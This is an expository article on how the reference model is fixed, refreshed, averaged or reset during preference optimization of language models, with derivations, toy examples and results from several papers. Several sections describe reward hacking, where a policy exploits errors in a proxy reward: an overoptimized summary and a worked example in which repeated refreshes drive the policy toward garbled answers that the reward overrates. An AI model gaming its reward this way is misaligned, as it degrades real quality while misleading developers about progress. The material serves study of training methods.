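# Resetting or updating the reference model during preference optimization

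## The reference model and the three ways to move it

In preference training, developers train a language model to give responses that people, or an automatic stand-in for people, judge to be better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. Most methods keep a second copy of the model, called the reference model, and the training objective penalises the model being trained when its output probabilities move away from those of the copy. By default, the reference model never changes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning.

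Developers can periodically overwrite the reference model with the current model, or update it as a running average of the model being trained. They can also leave the reference model fixed and pull the trained model back toward it. The choice affects how far training can move a model from its starting point. That distance matters because a model's score on the training objective can keep improving while its writing, or its ability at some unrelated task, gets worse.

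The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The starting model is the policy before preference training, and it serves as the reference until the first reference update.

### The penalty and its purposes

The older route to preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a numerical score. The policy then trains to write answers with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, express the goal as a single quantity for training to maximize:

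$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the dataset, y is a response from the policy π_θ with weights θ, r(x, y) is the score, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference π_ref. A larger β penalizes that movement more strongly.

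To estimate the KL term, one samples responses from the policy and averages the natural logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The penalty is zero for a response that both models consider equally probable, and about 2.3β for one that the policy considers ten times as probable as the reference does, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at every token (a word or piece of a word).

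Preference optimization penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model because the score only approximates what people want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term proxy reward for any such approximation, whether it comes from a reward model, a rule-based check or another language model acting as judge. A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, often the starting model's own, and its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Training the policy to score well will lead it to text that the reward model overrates.

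*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives this reason for the penalty and two more. The penalty keeps the responses varied. In tasks where the labellers judged only the style of a text, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, so the reference model partly defined the task. This makes replacing the reference awkward, because the new copy contains whatever faults the policy has at that moment, and the penalty then discourages the policy from correcting them.

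### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy π* takes the reference and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A small β makes that factor steep. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

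$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The remaining ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, under which the chance that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference. With ρ(y) for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which tells how many times as probable the policy makes a response as the reference does, the loss is

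$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The policy's implicit reward for a response y is β log ρ(y). Training increases the margin, which is the implicit reward for y_w minus that for y_l.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calculates the loss for one preference pair. The prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The preferred answer talks about magic coins, and the rejected one reads like a textbook. The preferred answer has a log-probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference model, and the rejected answer has −12.8 and −12.5. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.08 and −0.03. The margin is therefore 0.11, which gives a loss of −log σ(0.11)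 = −log 0.527 ≈ 0.64.

The policy in this example still assigns the textbook answer about twelve times the probability of the coins answer. Its shift still counts as progress under DPO because the loss measures only change since the reference. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets both implicit rewards to zero and raises the loss to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The pair then pushes on the policy about as strongly as it did at the start of training, apart from the effect of the small margin already gained.

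### What a policy can lose on the way

Drift is the policy's movement away from the starting model. Training is meant to cause some drift, and KL divergence measures the wanted and unwanted movement together. Separate literatures developed their own terms for the unwanted part, and *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) brings them together.

Language drift is the part of drift that harms fluency or meaning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) formally define it as a model's KL divergence from the distribution of human language. They treat this quantity as real but impossible to compute in practice. Language drift can harm meaning even when the grammar is correct. One of their example models, reasoning about a dog-grooming bill, confuses the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog.

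The alignment tax is the performance a policy loses on general tasks that preference training did not target. Conversely, retention is how well the policy keeps the abilities and behaviours that training did not target. Measuring KL divergence from the starting model cannot replace measuring retention, since two policies with the same divergence may have lost different abilities or behaviours.

Overoptimization begins when further gains on the training objective make true quality worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes some examples. In one, a Reddit user complained that a landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month, and wanted a cold beer. A policy trained too hard against its reward model wrote a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a misspelled plea for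 help. The reward model rated summaries like this highly, but this one omits the beer, and the compromise offer seems to be a stock phrase. Much the same wording appears in the policy's summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and about somebody's old scars.

DPO has no explicit reward model to exploit, but *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) points out that quality also falls under DPO as the policy moves away from the reference. Following earlier work, the paper attributes this to probability shifting towards responses unlike any in the training data.

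### The complaint about a frozen reference

The algebra used to derive DPO also shows where learning stops when the reference is frozen. At the optimum, r(x, y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Responses with higher rewards have become more probable relative to the reference by exactly enough for the KL penalty to cancel their advantage, so no change to the policy can improve the objective.

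Practitioners notice this as a slowdown in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report, describes the KL term coming to dominate the loss over a long run, which shrinks policy updates and penalizes even useful divergence. Roitman describes the same problem in DPO as a stale reference model.

DPO works somewhat differently because its loss has no separate penalty to grow. Gorbatovski and colleagues focus instead on the logistic function in the loss. As the margin widens, the weight on a pair shrinks towards zero and the loss surface flattens. DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and they suspect that a flat loss surface makes the decline in preferred responses hard to reverse once it has begun. Updating the reference returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature.

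One fair objection is that the penalty is meant to stop the policy. When training plateaus, the reference may be blocking real improvement or it may be blocking the fridge summary, and a developer can't tell which from the training curve alone. The case for loosening the constraint is stronger when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent teams have dropped the KL penalty altogether for such tasks. They also warn that dropping it with a learned reward model or a language-model judge invites reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the proxy.

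Sullivan and Koller prove, however, that a reward for correct final answers alone permits unlimited language drift, because it does not score the reasoning that leads to the answer. They also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach. This second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it does not establish how much a given cap lowers that reward. Their definition also counts growing certainty about the right answer as drift, so part of the conflict between limiting drift and maximizing reward comes from the definition.

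### Three operations

A developer can use three operations to update a frozen reference model, or to undo some of the drift that an updated reference allowed. In the table, θ is the policy's weights, θ_ref the reference's, and θ₀ the starting model's.

| Operation | Weights that change | Rule | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refresh | Reference | Every τ steps, θ_ref ← θ | Hard update, reference reset |
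| Trailing average | Reference | θ_ref ← ηθ_ref + (1 − η)θ | Soft update, EMA anchor |
| Policy reset | Policy | Every n steps, move θ back to earlier or averaged weights | Elastic Reset |

An exponential moving average (EMA) is a running average in which older weights count progressively less. The decay η is the fraction of the old average kept at each update. TR-DPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues' variant of DPO, can use either reference update, and its mixing weight α equals 1 − η. Elastic Reset also keeps an average of the policy's weights, but uses it to reset the policy. Each reset replaces the policy's weights with the average, then returns the average to θ₀.

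These operations limit different things. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy identical to the reference incurs no penalty, so any policy that does better on the full objective must have a KL divergence of at most 1/β, or 10 when β is 0.1. This limit applies to the whole run, regardless of its length.

A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes. Each refresh resets the penalty to zero, and the policy can then drift again from its current position. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies refreshing the anchor this way on the grounds that it "follows progress without allowing a single large drift". Many small drifts in the same direction are still possible, because the objective no longer refers to the starting model. When the reference is a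 trailing average of the policy's weights, the penalty closely tracks the policy's speed. If the weights move by the same amount at every update, the average settles η/(1 − η) updates behind, which is 99 updates when η = 0.99. If they move twice as far per update, the distance between the policy and the average doubles, and the penalty grows.

In a policy reset, the developer gives up some recent learning to move the policy's weights back toward the starting model. A reset can be combined with a penalty for diverging from that model, which stays fixed.

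Anyone who moves the reference has to measure drift separately, because the KL in the training log is the distance to the current reference and drops to zero at each refresh, no matter how far the policy has moved. For this reason, Gorbatovski and colleagues measure drift from the original fine-tuned model. Moving the reference in DPO also takes more memory. Roitman notes that a developer can compute all of a frozen reference's log-probabilities before training and then remove the model from memory, which isn't possible with a moving reference.

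Papers use the word "reset" for opposite operations. Elastic Reset moves the policy back, while the "Reference Resets" of Ackermann and colleagues move the reference forward, even though Michael Noukhovitch is an author of both papers. NVIDIA's "reference policy reset" also moves the reference forward, but it clears the optimizer's running statistics at the same time, so any change that follows may not be due to the refresh alone. The reference model can also be confused with the "old policy" in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. The old policy is a snapshot that PPO replaces after every round of data collection and uses to clip overlarge updates within the round, so it keeps changing even when the reference model is fixed.

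## What repeated refreshes do to the training target

Suppose a developer trains a policy until the penalized objective stops improving, copies the policy into the reference, and trains again in the same way. Under ideal conditions, this produces exactly the same policy as a single run with a weaker penalty (a lower β). If refreshing the reference works better than lowering β, the advantage must come from ways that real training departs from those conditions.

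### The target after several stages

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy π\* is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a compact way to see why. For any policy π on a given prompt, writing the reward in the objective as β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

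The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

Now call each round of training against one reference a stage. The first stage uses the starting model π₀ as its reference, and a refresh precedes every later stage. If each stage reaches its optimum, then

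$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{k-2}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where ∝ means "equal up to the rescaling". Since k/β is the same as 1/(β/k), the policy after k stages is the optimum of a single run from the starting model with penalty β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 have the same target as one run at 0.06. If β changes between stages, the reciprocals add: one stage at 0.5 and one at 0.25 match a single run at 1/6.

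Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence, as do Huang, Jiang and colleagues in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). It implies that a developer who wants to add refreshes without loosening the overall constraint has to raise β in proportion to the number of stages. If β stays fixed and the refreshes continue indefinitely, the constraint disappears and the target puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) accordingly treats the choice of reference as a choice between optimizing the penalized objective, with a fixed reference, and optimizing the reward alone, with a reference that moves at every iteration.

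Repeated refreshes cannot make the training target include a response that the original reference cannot produce. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that the optimum gives such a response zero probability, because the formula multiplies the reference's probability, which is zero, by another factor. Each later stage starts from the same zero, so the result doesn't change. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is responses so rare that training never samples them.

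### Three answers and a flawed reward

A small example shows what the accumulated multiplication does when the reward is wrong about one answer. A model can give a good, mediocre or garbled answer to a prompt, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy reward is right about the first two but gives the garbled answer 1.5. The starting model gives the three answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. With β = 1, each stage multiplies the current probabilities by e¹, e^0.5 and e^1.5, then rescales them to sum to 1.

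| Stages completed | Good | Mediocre | Garbled | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.36 |

For the first three stages the policy improves, mostly by replacing mediocre answers with good ones. Meanwhile, the odds of the garbled answer relative to the good one start at 1 to 30 and grow by a factor of about 1.65 per stage, so the garbled answer becomes more likely than the good one in the seventh. By the eighth stage the policy is much worse than the starting model, even though the proxy reward has risen throughout.

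The KL divergence from the current reference doesn't show how far the model has moved from its starting point either. It is 0.034 at the end of the first stage and 0.035 at the end of the eighth, and it stays below 0.05 in between. After eight stages, the divergence from the starting model is 2.6.

All of this can happen without refreshing. A single run at β = 0.125 has the same target as the eight stages and produces just as much garbled text once it reaches that target. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that, with a fixed reference, the effect of errors in the proxy reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

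As k/β increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and proxy reward over the policy's current answers. So the policy keeps improving as long as its answers with higher proxy reward also tend to have higher true value. In the example, the covariance turns negative soon after the third stage, and the average true value starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild regularity conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization of the proxy strengthens, and calls this turning point the hacking threshold.

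Each application of the factor exp(r/β) tilts the policy towards high rewards. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, warns that repeated reference updates can accumulate tilt. A second penalty, tied permanently to the starting model, puts a ceiling on it. Let that second penalty have strength β₀, and write the policy after stage k as proportional to π₀ exp(a_k r), so that a_k measures the accumulated tilt. Solving for the optimum of each stage gives

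$$a_k=\frac{1+\beta\,a_{k-1}}{\beta+\beta_0},\qquad a_0=0$$

which climbs towards 1/β₀ and stops there. With β = 1 and β₀ = 0.25, the three-answer policy never gets past the mixture in the table's fourth-stage row, however often the developer refreshes. The price is that the final target is once again that of a fixed reference, at strength β₀.

### How the same target can give different results

The equivalence applies to the policy that perfect training would reach. Real training uses a limited number of steps and samples, so two runs with the same target can have very different policies when they stop. Ackermann and colleagues found such a difference on a summarization task, where refreshing the reference model gave a higher true reward than using a weaker β or gradually weakening it.

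Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest case, each update changes a response's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. In the three-answer example, the average proxy reward starts at 0.66, so the good answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, and the garbled answer's at 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008. The first update therefore raises the good answer's logit about twelve times as much as the garbled answer's, even though the exact optimum favours the garbled answer over the good one.

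Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this observation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If the proxy reward is wrong only about responses that are improbable at the start, then training on the proxy yields nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, over a run of limited length. The longer the run, the more improbable those responses must be at the start, and the threshold shrinks exponentially with run length. Their analysis uses a simplified model with no KL penalty, but it suggests that some runs avoid reward hacking because they are short, even though people credit β. Refreshes that keep a run productive for longer also give the garbled answer more time to become probable.

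Training pushes weakly on rare good answers, just as it does on rare bad ones. Shang and colleagues prove that when mediocre responses start out more probable than the best response, they can gain probability and delay policy-gradient training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that in some settings a developer gets better results by giving mediocre responses an artificially low reward, or by withholding credit for partly correct ones.

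The route also matters because of sampling. Some methods draw a batch of responses from the reference model once, weight them by reward and train on the fixed batch. Shu and colleagues calculate that if the responses in the batch account for a share s of the target's probability, the best policy confined to those responses falls β log(1/s) short of the optimum. Further passes over the same data can't close this gap. When the reference solves a problem with probability p, making correct solutions dominate the target takes on the order of 1/p samples. Refreshing the reference and sampling again helps because correct solutions are more common in the new policy's output. This benefit comes from the fresh samples, though, and most reinforcement learning already samples from a recent policy whether or not the reference moves.

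### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues set aside sampling error and reward error and ask what the reference contributes on its own. They define a policy's response coverage, C, as the inverse of the probability that it gives one of the highest-reward responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. This is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response, so lower is better. A starting model with a coverage of 6 on a single prompt gives the best response one time in six. Twenty-five samples from it would include that response about 99% of the time, so one might expect training to easily make it the usual answer.

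Their theorem shows that training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO builds, can be very difficult with a fixed reference or with no penalty at all. Let ε be the largest shortfall from the maximum reward that the developer will accept. The construction has one prompt, whose best response has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6. The second-best response has reward 1 − 3ε and starting probability 1/3. At least 1/ε other responses have reward 0 and share the remaining probability of 1/2.

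At the start, the two useful responses have nearly the same advantage, but the second-best is twice as probable, so its logit rises almost twice as fast. Both take probability from the worthless responses, and the reward rises at every step. The worthless responses lose probability slowly, because each is too rare for an update to lower its logit much. As they decline, the second-best response's lead over the best one grows, and the best one eventually becomes rarer than it was in the starting model. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. When the worthless responses are almost gone, the only thing left to learn is the difference of 3ε between the top two. The updates that would teach it are proportional to the probability of the best response, which by then is tiny, so the reward curve stays flat for a long time.

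A KL penalty towards the starting model fails to prevent this, even though the starting model gives the best response quite often, because the developer has to keep the penalty weak. In this construction, β must be below about 2.2ε for the penalized optimum to lie within ε of the maximum reward. A penalty that weak pulls the model back noticeably only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

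The number of steps needed is at least e^(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε), where α is the learning rate, which the theorem caps at 1/5. At the highest permitted learning rate, this bound rises from less than one step for ε = 0.01 to about 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and about 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. For the tolerances that most developers care about, the theorem shows that collapse is possible but not that it takes many steps.

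A simulation in the same paper suggests that the constants are loose. Huang and colleagues altered the construction to make the collapse easier to see, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best response. Using exact gradients, they counted the steps until the average reward reached 0.99:

| Reference | β | Steps to reward 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
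| Refreshed every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

At step 2,911, the run in the middle row was in its thirtieth stage, so the β/k rule gives an effective β of 1.28/30, or about 0.043. Its target was therefore almost exactly the same as the fixed-reference run's, and it reached that target in two-fifths of the time, so the speedup came from the path the policy took. In the fastest run, each stage must have stopped well short of its optimum, because 52 exact stages would have moved the policy far past the goal.

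Huang and colleagues extend the warning to online DPO, in which the policy generates new response pairs during training while the reference stays fixed. They argue that the warning applies because online DPO has the same optimum as the penalized objective. This argument is weaker than the theorem because collapse depends on the path that training takes, and methods with the same optimum can take different paths.

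### Approximate policy mirror descent

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose refreshing the reference and using a strong penalty, a method they call approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). Mirror descent is an older family of optimization methods that take a series of limited steps, each measured from the current position. APMD copies the current policy into the reference, trains until the policy is close to the optimum for that reference, and repeats. The analysis allows for a small error at every stage, which the derivation of β/k does not.

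A strong penalty helps because it keeps each stage's target near its reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, the target can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and e^100 when β = 0.01. A policy-gradient update becomes weak when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the target favours, and a limit of 2.7 keeps every response's target probability within reach. A strong penalty against a fixed reference would have the same advantage but would keep the policy near the starting model, whereas refreshing the reference lets the policy move further.

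If every stage is exact, the best responses never become less probable, and after k stages the average reward is within β log(C)/k of the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage. For approximate stages Huang and colleagues prove almost the same bound:

$$\text{shortfall after }T\text{ stages}\;\le\;\frac{\beta\log(2C)}{T}$$

The number of stages needed depends on coverage, C, only through its logarithm. A starting model that gives the best response once in 600 attempts instead of once in six needs fewer than three times as many stages. With C = 6 and β = 1, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes 249 stages.

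The catch is the accuracy that the theorem demands of each stage. The KL divergence between the policy and the stage's exact optimum must be no more than

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

because errors in early stages carry over into the references of later ones. For the 249 stages above, that is about six billionths. Even a shortfall of 0.1, which takes 25 stages, requires about one millionth. What the developer gets in return is a guarantee that, for most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. "Most" means at least 80% of prompts in the 249-stage case.

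Meeting the tolerance does not have to take an impractical number of gradient steps. For a simplified PPO with refreshes and no clipping, Huang and colleagues show that the total number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with exponential growth for REINFORCE with a fixed reference. They obtain similar results for other methods, including simplified versions of the one used to train the Kimi models. A variant that draws new samples from the current policy at every step still needs the strong penalty, so the benefit of a nearby reference is distinct from the benefit of fresh data.

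They conclude from this that a developer who refreshes the reference should use a stronger β than would suit a fixed one, and should train each stage far enough that errors do not build up. Common recipes take between one and four gradient steps per stage, and either drop the penalty or set it as though the reference were fixed. The simulation supports the first recommendation more clearly than the second, since refreshing every 10 steps beat refreshing every 100. Refreshing every 10 steps was also the quickest of the five intervals that Huang and colleagues tried, which ranged from 1 to 100 steps.

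### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The bound on the shortfall holds for any sequence of policies that meets the accuracy requirement. Proving that an algorithm will meet it in a reasonable number of steps is harder, and those proofs assume softmax-linear policies. In such a policy, each response has fixed numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into a logit. The proofs also assume the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. Real preference training usually changes the lower layers too, which can affect responses to unrelated prompts. The theory also treats a response as a single choice, but a model writes it token by token, and the probability ratio between two policies can become very large over a long text.

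For preference training, a more serious assumption is that the reward is correct. In these theorems, the "best response" is the one with the highest reward, whatever the source of that reward. In the three-answer example, it is the garbled answer. The starting model's coverage of that answer is 100, so exact refreshes at β = 1 are guaranteed to bring the average proxy reward within log(100)/k of 1.5 after k stages. After eight stages it is 1.31. An algorithm that preserves coverage will keep the policy able to produce garbled text and then converge on it. A fixed-reference run that stalled on the mediocre answer would have a true value of about 0.5, which is better than the 0.36 produced by eight exact stages.

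Coverage is also a narrow measure, because it is averaged over the training prompts and counts only the top-scoring responses to them. A policy trained on mathematics could keep excellent coverage throughout training and still lose its ability to translate French, or come to write proofs in only one way where it used to have several.

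## Pulling the policy back: Elastic Reset

Refreshing the reference lets a policy move further from its starting model, whereas Elastic Reset periodically moves the policy back. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that it earned more reward with less drift in the same number of steps, without changing the training objective. Their 2023 experiments used models of up to seven billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the much larger models that developers train now.

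### The algorithm

Elastic Reset keeps three sets of weights: the policy θ, a running average θ̄ of the policy, and the starting model θ₀. A run with a KL penalty already stores θ₀ as its reference, so the average is the only extra set of weights.

1. Set both θ and θ̄ to θ₀.
2. Train the policy in the usual way, and update the average as training goes on: θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ.
3. After every n training steps, overwrite the policy with the average: θ ← θ̄.
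4. Then overwrite the average with the starting model: θ̄ ← θ₀.
5. Keep the value function as it is, and return to step 2.

The value function is a second network that PPO trains alongside the policy. It predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn, and PPO compares the finished response's reward with that prediction. Keeping the value function at each reset avoids the delay of training a new one, although its predictions describe the policy as it was just before the reset.

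The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If they were swapped, the policy would return to the starting model and lose everything it had learned. In the actual order, the starting model affects the policy only through the average. After each reset, the average starts again at θ₀ and follows the policy, and the next reset pulls the policy back towards the start by however far the average still lags behind it.

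### The translation game

One of the tests is a translation game from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), an earlier paper on language drift. One model turns a French photo caption into English, and a second turns that English into German. Training rewards both models only for the German, so nothing stops the English from drifting away from normal English. Human captions exist in all three languages, so the drift is easy to measure with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human one.

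Plain policy-gradient training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. When Lee and colleagues froze the first model and trained only the second, German still reached 22.4, so the drift in English accounted for only about two points of the gain. They then added a reward for English that a separate language model found probable, and another for English that matched the photo. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the two rewards together brought English back to 23.7 and raised German to 27.9, which shows that less drift could go together with a better task score in this game.

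Those extra rewards need a second language model and a set of photos. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy that needs neither, based on research into how human languages evolve. In iterated learning, each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples produced by the one before, a limit researchers call the learning bottleneck. Regular patterns survive because a learner can work them out from a few examples, while arbitrary quirks tend to die out.

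Seeded iterated learning applies the idea to a pretrained model, the student. Each round begins by copying the student to make a teacher, which trains on the task for a while and drifts a little. The teacher then translates a batch of captions, and the student trains for a limited number of steps to imitate those translations. The receiving model adapts to the new student before the next round. The student keeps its weights between rounds and is never reset to the pretrained model.

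In Lu and colleagues' version of the game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The drifted model repeated final words and full stops, and invented words such as "cfighting" when it encountered a rare term. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points while keeping the English score at its starting level. In most rounds, a separate language model also assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher it had copied, as one would expect if imitation filters out quirks.

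The procedure protected against drift only while it was in use. When Lu and colleagues switched it off after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary training, the English score fell sharply each time while the German score kept rising. A developer who stops using Elastic Reset partway through a run would probably see something similar, since the reward that caused the drift is still there.

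### Resets in reinforcement learning

Elastic Reset also draws on a technique for agents that play video games and control simulated robots. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that such agents tend to overfit to their earliest experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. Its remedy is to erase part or all of the network at intervals and let it learn again. The paper resets the agent's networks entirely every 200,000 steps for one algorithm, and only the last layer every 20,000 steps for another. Aaron Courville co-wrote this paper and the ones on seeded iterated learning and Elastic Reset.

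Erasing a network is practical there because the agent can quickly relearn from past experience stored in a replay buffer. Even so, *AltNet* (2025) notes that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. Language-model training with REINFORCE or PPO has no replay buffer, as it discards each batch of responses soon after using it. Resetting to random weights would also destroy the model's ability to use language. Elastic Reset therefore resets towards a pretrained model, and it uses an average of weights so that the policy keeps some of its progress. Noukhovitch and colleagues credit the average for the policy's quick recovery after each reset.

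### Scores on the translation game

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the game with five random seeds for 50,000 updates, with a reset every 23,000 updates and η = 0.99.

| Training method | German (task) | English (retention) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Multitask training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Multitask training keeps mixing supervised translation examples into the run. Elastic Reset beat it on both the German and English scores. Compared with plain REINFORCE, Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower on German but 6.7 points higher on English. The KL penalty recovered only 1.2 points of English.

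These rows cannot be compared with the earlier papers' results, because the 2023 set-up was evidently stronger from the start. In 2019, a model that Lee and colleagues trained to translate French into German without going through English scored 30.7, which is lower than every German score in the table.

The comparison also gives only one result for each method, though most of them have a parameter that can be tuned. Lu and colleagues varied the weight on the supervised examples in multitask training and got very different results. With a low weight, the German score was close to that of seeded iterated learning, but the English drifted badly. At a weight of 5, the drift stopped, and the German score ended 3.6 points lower than seeded iterated learning's. A KL penalty has a similar parameter, β. The comparison shows that one value of β preserved little English, but it doesn't show what a stronger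 penalty would have done.

### Plotting reward against drift

For this sort of reason, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the usual test metrics are not enough, and they compare methods by how they trade reward against drift. They evaluate the policy at many points during a run and plot each as a dot, with drift on one axis and reward on the other. The path of dots usually starts at low reward and no drift, then moves towards more of both. A method is better if its path reaches a higher reward at the same drift. The frontier is the outer edge of all the dots, where no other dot has both more reward and less drift.

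Final scores can mislead because they depend on when the run stops. REINFORCE ends the translation game scoring higher on German and lower on English than Elastic Reset, but an earlier REINFORCE checkpoint would have scored lower on German and higher on English. The table can't show whether that checkpoint would have matched Elastic Reset, but a plot of both scores across checkpoints can.

The stopping point matters even more for a method with resets. In a run of 50,000 updates with resets at 23,000 and 46,000, the last measurement comes 4,000 updates after a reset, when drift should be near a low point. If the run had stopped at 45,999, the last measurement would have come after almost 23,000 updates of uninterrupted drift.

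On the plot, a reset appears as a jump back to less drift and normally somewhat less reward. The reset has helped if the policy then earns more reward at each level of drift than it did before. If the policy retraces its earlier path, the reset has only undone some training, and the developer could have had the same model by stopping early.

The plot is only as reliable as its measure of drift. English BLEU detects damage to photo captions but would miss, for example, a loss of arithmetic ability. Picking the best checkpoint from the frontier also requires a trustworthy measure of both plotted quantities, which the translation game provides but most preference training doesn't.

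### Film reviews and a technical chatbot

The second experiment was closer to ordinary preference training. A language model continued film reviews from IMDB, and a classifier rewarded it for positive sentiment. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, against 0.596 for the baseline, PPO. Drift was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. Elastic Reset scored 33.32 ± 0.23 and PPO 33.45 ± 0.40, a difference well within the error. The results suggest that Elastic Reset achieves slightly higher reward at about the same drift, a much smaller improvement than in the translation game.

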